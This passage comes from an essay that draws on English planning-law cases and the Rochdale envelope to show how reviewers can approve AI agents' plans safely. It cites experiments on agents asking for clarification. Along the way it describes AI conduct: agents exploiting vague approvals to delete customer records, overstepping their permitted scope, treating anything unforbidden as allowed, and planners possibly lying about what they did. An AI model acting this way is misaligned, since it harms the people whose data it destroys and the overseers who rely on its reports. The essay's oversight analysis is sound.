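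The first was the Queen's Bench Division's *R. v Rochdale M.B.C* (1999), usually called *Tew*. The application covered a site of 213 hectares and gave no design, size or scale for the development. The developers supplied a masterplan and some floor-space figures, and their consultants assessed the effects of building to those. But the developers had marked the masterplan as illustrative, and the council expressly declined to approve it when granting permission. Mr Justice Sullivan quashed the permission because the council had considered the effects of one development and then permitted something that might be quite different.

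An AI planner could request approval to "remove data no longer needed, such as temporary build files". The reviewer pictures the build files, but the approval covers all data that is no longer needed. The reviewer has to either limit the approval to temporary build files or assess everything else the sentence allows.

Rochdale's council argued that it had kept tight control, since the developers would need its approval for the details. Sullivan disagreed because a council that grants outline permission has accepted the principle of the development and can't stop the project if it later finds that the harm is worse than expected. The public also had weaker rights to comment when the details came up for approval.

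The developers revised their application, and the same High Court judge upheld the new permission in *Milne, R (on the application of) v Rochdale Metropolitan Borough Council* (2000). The application still left open the design of every building and, on 13 of the 20 plots, everything else that the law allows a developer to reserve for later approval. But it now set firm limits. The largest plot, for example, could hold one warehouse of 80,412 square meters, 25 meters high, with 804 parking spaces. The council's conditions tied the development to the layout and heights that the consultants had assessed, and the consultants had assumed the worst case for anything still open.

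The opponents' lawyer wanted every detail settled in advance. Sullivan replied that doing this for a project expected to take 15 to 20 years would produce "an immensely detailed work of fiction". A storage plan would likewise be guesswork if it named the backups to delete before anyone had tested them.

Sullivan also addressed a version of the objection that any sentence permits something terrible. In theory, the council might later approve a building in a shocking color, but this was unlikely, so nobody had to assess that possibility. The council could also assume that other regulators, such as those controlling pollution, would do their jobs reasonably well.

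A plan reviewer can borrow this test but has to be careful with the word "likely". The reviewer of the storage plan thought customer records were unlikely to be deleted, but the executor's savings target gave it a reason to delete them. It is safer to ignore a harmful refinement only if an enforced rule blocks it, or if it wouldn't help the executor meet its target and isn't a plausible mistake.

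### The Rochdale envelope

Planners now call this approach the Rochdale envelope. The Planning Inspectorate's *Nationally Significant Infrastructure Projects* (2018) explains how to use it for projects such as offshore wind farms, whose developers may not know which turbines they will buy. The application might set a maximum number of turbines and a maximum blade tip height. The developer then assesses the combination of parameters likely to do the most harm, and the final consent must not allow anything beyond those parameters.

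Developers also have to explain why they need the flexibility. The Planning Inspectorate warns them against treating the envelope as a blanket excuse for missing detail, or setting limits so wide that they could build a different project from the one they assessed. IEMA, a professional body for environmental assessors, advises that the assessment should consider any version of a development that the parameters don't rule out.

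Limits that are safe separately can be harmful in combination. The Planning Inspectorate gives the example of noise and air pollution that affect the same animals. In the storage plan, deleting old backups may be fine while the live data is intact, and reorganizing the live data may be fine while the backups exist. A plan that permits both at once could leave the company with no good copy.

The Crown Estate's *Headroom in Cumulative Offshore Windfarm Impacts for Seabirds* (2021) describes how assessing the worst case can delay or block a new project by overstating harm. Wind farms, especially recent ones, rarely install as many turbines as their consent allows. But when English developers estimate how many seabirds a new wind farm and its neighbors will kill in total, they generally have to count all the turbines the neighbors were allowed to build. The estimate can therefore be much higher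 than the real harm, and The Crown Estate calls the difference "headroom".

A reviewer who adds up the worst cases of every plan approved so far will have the same problem. Worse, an executor could still use the leftover permission months later. For two wind farms, the developer and regulators agreed on a "close-out condition", under which the developer can build nothing more once it reports that construction has finished. Approval of an AI plan could likewise expire when the job ends.

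### Where the comparison breaks down

These cases show that a worst-case rule is clear enough for courts and developers to work with, but not how much harm it prevents. AI plans also differ from business parks in several ways.

The most important consideration is who fills the gaps in the plan. Sullivan could dismiss the possibility of a rainbow-colored warehouse because the council itself would approve the colors. An AI executor usually fills the gaps on its own, so the reviewer can rely on using its own judgment later only if the executor has to come back for approval.

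A plan reviewer also has far less time than a council. The Rochdale official's report to the council ran to 116 pages, which is reasonable for a project lasting over a decade but far too long for a storage cleanup. Neighbors can see a warehouse going up, but an agent can delete a database in seconds, so limits on an agent have to work before it acts. However, a plan reviewer can use refinement sampling to try out a storage plan on a copy of the disks, whereas a council can't build a trial business park.

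### Approving the open choices later

If the planner can't settle a choice yet, the reviewer can approve the rest of the plan and require a second approval for that choice. The storage plan might have the executor test which backups still work, then submit a list of those it proposes to delete.

Under European law, as InforMEA summarizes it, the authority should normally assess a project's effects at the first of the two decisions. It assesses effects at the second only if nobody could have identified them earlier, and the second decision can't go beyond the limits set by the first.

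English law once left out the later assessment, which led to the dispute in the House of Lords case *Regina v. London Borough of Bromley (Respondents) ex parte Barker (FC) (Appellant)* (2006). A council had given outline permission for a leisure development at Crystal Palace without a formal environmental assessment. The later details included an 18-screen cinema with 4,800 seats and 950 parking spaces. Several councillors wanted an assessment, but their legal adviser told them it was too late to require one. The House of Lords held that the English regulations didn't properly implement European law, because they never allowed an assessment at the second stage. It added that the need for a second assessment depends on how well the first one identified the effects.

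What a reviewer can block at a second approval depends on the power kept at the first. In the UK Supreme Court's *C G Fry & Son Limited (Appellant) v Secretary of State* (2025), a council had granted outline permission for a housing development in 2015. In 2020, a government agency warned that new housing could pollute a protected wetland nearby, and the council refused to approve the remaining details of 190 homes without an assessment. The court ruled against the council because the wetland was protected by government policy but not by the relevant regulations, and the council could withhold approval only over matters it had reserved. An AI planner gains no similar right to proceed when its plan is approved, so a reviewer can reserve the power to stop the work for any reason, and should say so in the approval.

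The executor shouldn't be able to make the second decision a formality. If it has already switched the company to a new system that can't read the old backups, there is little point in asking whether to keep them. The Rochdale developers had sought separate, full permission for a road to serve the business park. Sullivan quashed that permission as well, because there was no case for the road without the park. A reviewer should hold back any early step that makes sense only if the second decision has a particular outcome.

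Second approvals also add to reviewer fatigue. The paid testers described earlier blocked far fewer dangerous commands after 50 prompts. If every plan left five choices open and each needed its own approval, a reviewer would reach 50 prompts by the tenth plan. It makes sense to save second approvals for choices with high latitude and to group them into one request.

### Making silence mean no

Under default denial, the executor may do only what the approved plan states. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did the opposite, treating anything not clearly prohibited as allowed.

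The rule does little if a plan that mentions only "data" counts as having stated customer records. To enforce the rule, software needs a list of folders rather than a word like "data", so somebody has to translate the plan into one. If the executor writes that list after approval, the executor still makes the important choice without review, so the reviewer has to approve the list itself.

Default denial, under which the executor can delete only folders that the plan names, removes the reward for vagueness in the earlier model where the planner needed both approval and results. The vague plan, "Remove data no longer needed", did best in that model, passing review and meeting the savings target 70% of the time. Under default denial it deletes nothing because it names no folders. A plan to delete customer records must now name them, but the reviewer still has to reject it, and this reviewer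 objected only 40% of the time. The openly harmful plan therefore does best, succeeding 47% of the time. The reviewer would have to object about 78% of the time before the harmless plan, which succeeds 17% of the time, did better.

Security engineers have long applied a similar idea, least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) list it among ten principles for managing the risks of AI agents, and note that the evidence for them varies considerably. Ji and colleagues propose that the operating system intercept destructive commands and block them or ask for confirmation, so the limit holds even if the model ignores it. They didn't test this proposal. Such a block might have stopped the deletion at PocketOS.

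The main drawback of holding an agent to its plan is that the job stops whenever it needs something the plan didn't mention. If each step of a ten-step job has a 5% chance of this, about 40% of jobs will stop at least once. Agents rarely follow long plans step by step, so a rule that blocked every departure would stop far more jobs. The software should enforce the plan's limits on targets, tools and amounts, and let the agent choose its steps within them.

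### Requiring questions

A reviewer can also require the agent to ask when something important is unclear. In the five-decision model, this raises *s*, the chance that someone asks about an omitted decision. If *s* is 100% for the decision about customer records, a planner that answers truthfully gains nothing by omitting it.

Agents don't reliably ask for clarification on their own. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each worked through 100 sessions of underspecified office tasks in a simulated company and could ask the user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. In the sessions where they asked, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. A question at that point is early enough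 to correct a report in progress, but it may come after the agent has already deleted something.

The agents tested by Ji and colleagues asked questions more often when the target was less clear, but not consistently more often when the intent was less clear. Claude Haiku 4.5, running in Claude Code, asked in 42% of runs on contained systems and 47% on shared ones, so the possible damage made little difference. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent an obvious question to ask, such as which of four folders the user meant, while a larger risk doesn't point to any missing fact.

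So the requirement to ask shouldn't depend on the agent's own sense of doubt. Software could pause the job whenever a description matches more than one object or the agent is about to do something it can't undo.

Agents that ask more questions may finish less work. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 44.5% of runs and overstepped in 27%, while DeepSeek-V4 in OpenCode asked in 1.7% and overstepped in 46.3%. But DeepSeek also completed more jobs safely, 36.8% compared with Haiku's 21.4%. The questions may not explain these differences, because the models and the software also differed. One model asked at different rates in two harnesses but overstepped equally often in both.

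Training can improve an agent's judgment about when to ask. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of underspecified instructions and went ahead without asking on the rest, about one in seven. Across all instructions, including complete ones, it correctly judged whether to ask about 84% of the time. Agents using some other methods asked about as often but with much worse judgment.

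In *Asking What Matters* (2026), performance on underspecified software tasks often leveled off or fell as the number of questions rose. A model trained to ask relevant questions that users could answer matched GPT-5's performance with an average of 3.0 questions, compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

In all of these tests, the agents ask questions to get information. A planner that benefits from vagueness might ask "Shall I also clear out stale data?" and treat a yes as permission to delete customer records. The reviewer should hold questions to the same standard as plans, so a question about deletion should name what the executor would delete.

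### Changing what training rewards

Developers can apply the same rules when they score plans in training. The co-scientist project's guideline against vague passages made research plans more specific, but scoring specificity in general also rewards details that don't matter. A grader could instead penalize the plan for the worst outcome that each gap permits.

The next table compares three ways of scoring clauses added to "remove data no longer needed". The detail score is the one VAGO uses, the program that counts names and vague words. The other columns show how much each clause lowers the harm the grader counts against the plan.

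| Clause added | Detail score | Drop in expected harm | Drop in worst-case harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on Sunday night" | Rises from 0 to 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| "but no customer records" | Stays at 0 | 1.0 | 95 |
| "namely temporary build files only" | Stays at 0 | 1.45 | 100 |

A grader that fills gaps charitably scores a plan about the same with or without a promise to spare customer records, because it already assumes they won't be deleted. A grader that assumes the worst gives the planner a very strong reason to make that promise. It could also give the planner a reason to lie, as in the simulated shop, so developers would need to check the deletion log and penalize plans that it contradicts. No published experiment seems to have trained a planner this way.

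A reviewer can also judge a plan by its consequences. In hindsight-based training, the grader sees what happened, or a simulation of what would happen, before giving a score. For the storage plan, this replaces the reviewer's guess of 1.45 with the executor's real average harm of 51.5. Because the grader no longer has to guess, the planner can't benefit from a charitable reading.

Liang, Hu and colleagues tested an early version in *RLHS* (2025), on advice about shopping, restaurants and courses. Evaluators saw simulated outcomes before they rated the advice, and models trained on those ratings served users better than models trained on immediate ratings. They also argued mathematically that the method can help even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own model of the world. None of the experiments involved plans submitted for approval.

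For plans, the simulation has to fill gaps as the real executor would. If it always deletes build files, the grader is again scoring the charitable reading. The simulation also has to run long enough for the harm to appear. Suppose only a tenth of the harm from deleting customer records appears within a month, because few customers ask for their records so soon. A one-month simulation would put the plan's average harm at 6.5, which is under the reviewer's limit of 10.

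### Keeping the important line visible

Each of these rules makes plans longer, and a long plan can hide a bad decision just as effectively as a vague plan can. In the *Milne* case, Sullivan warned that describing every effect of a major project could leave the public and the council "losing the wood for the trees". A planner trained to list its limits might list forty of them, and a reviewer could miss the one about backups.

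Reviewers can limit the burden by reserving the strict rules for tasks that need them. Ji and colleagues consider full autonomy reasonable when a task changes a single object, such as a file, but recommend keeping a person involved when the task works through shared controls, such as those for deployment or network traffic. By that standard, deleting one temporary folder hardly needs a review, but a company-wide storage cleanup does.

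When a plan does need review, the reviewer could ask that it start with the most harmful outcome it permits, followed by its limits and the choices still open. For example, the storage plan could begin: "At worst, we lose backups that are over a year old. We will delete only those and temporary build files, up to 500 gigabytes, and keep copies for 30 days. We haven't chosen the backups yet and will send you the list before deleting any. If this doesn't free enough space, we will stop and ask."
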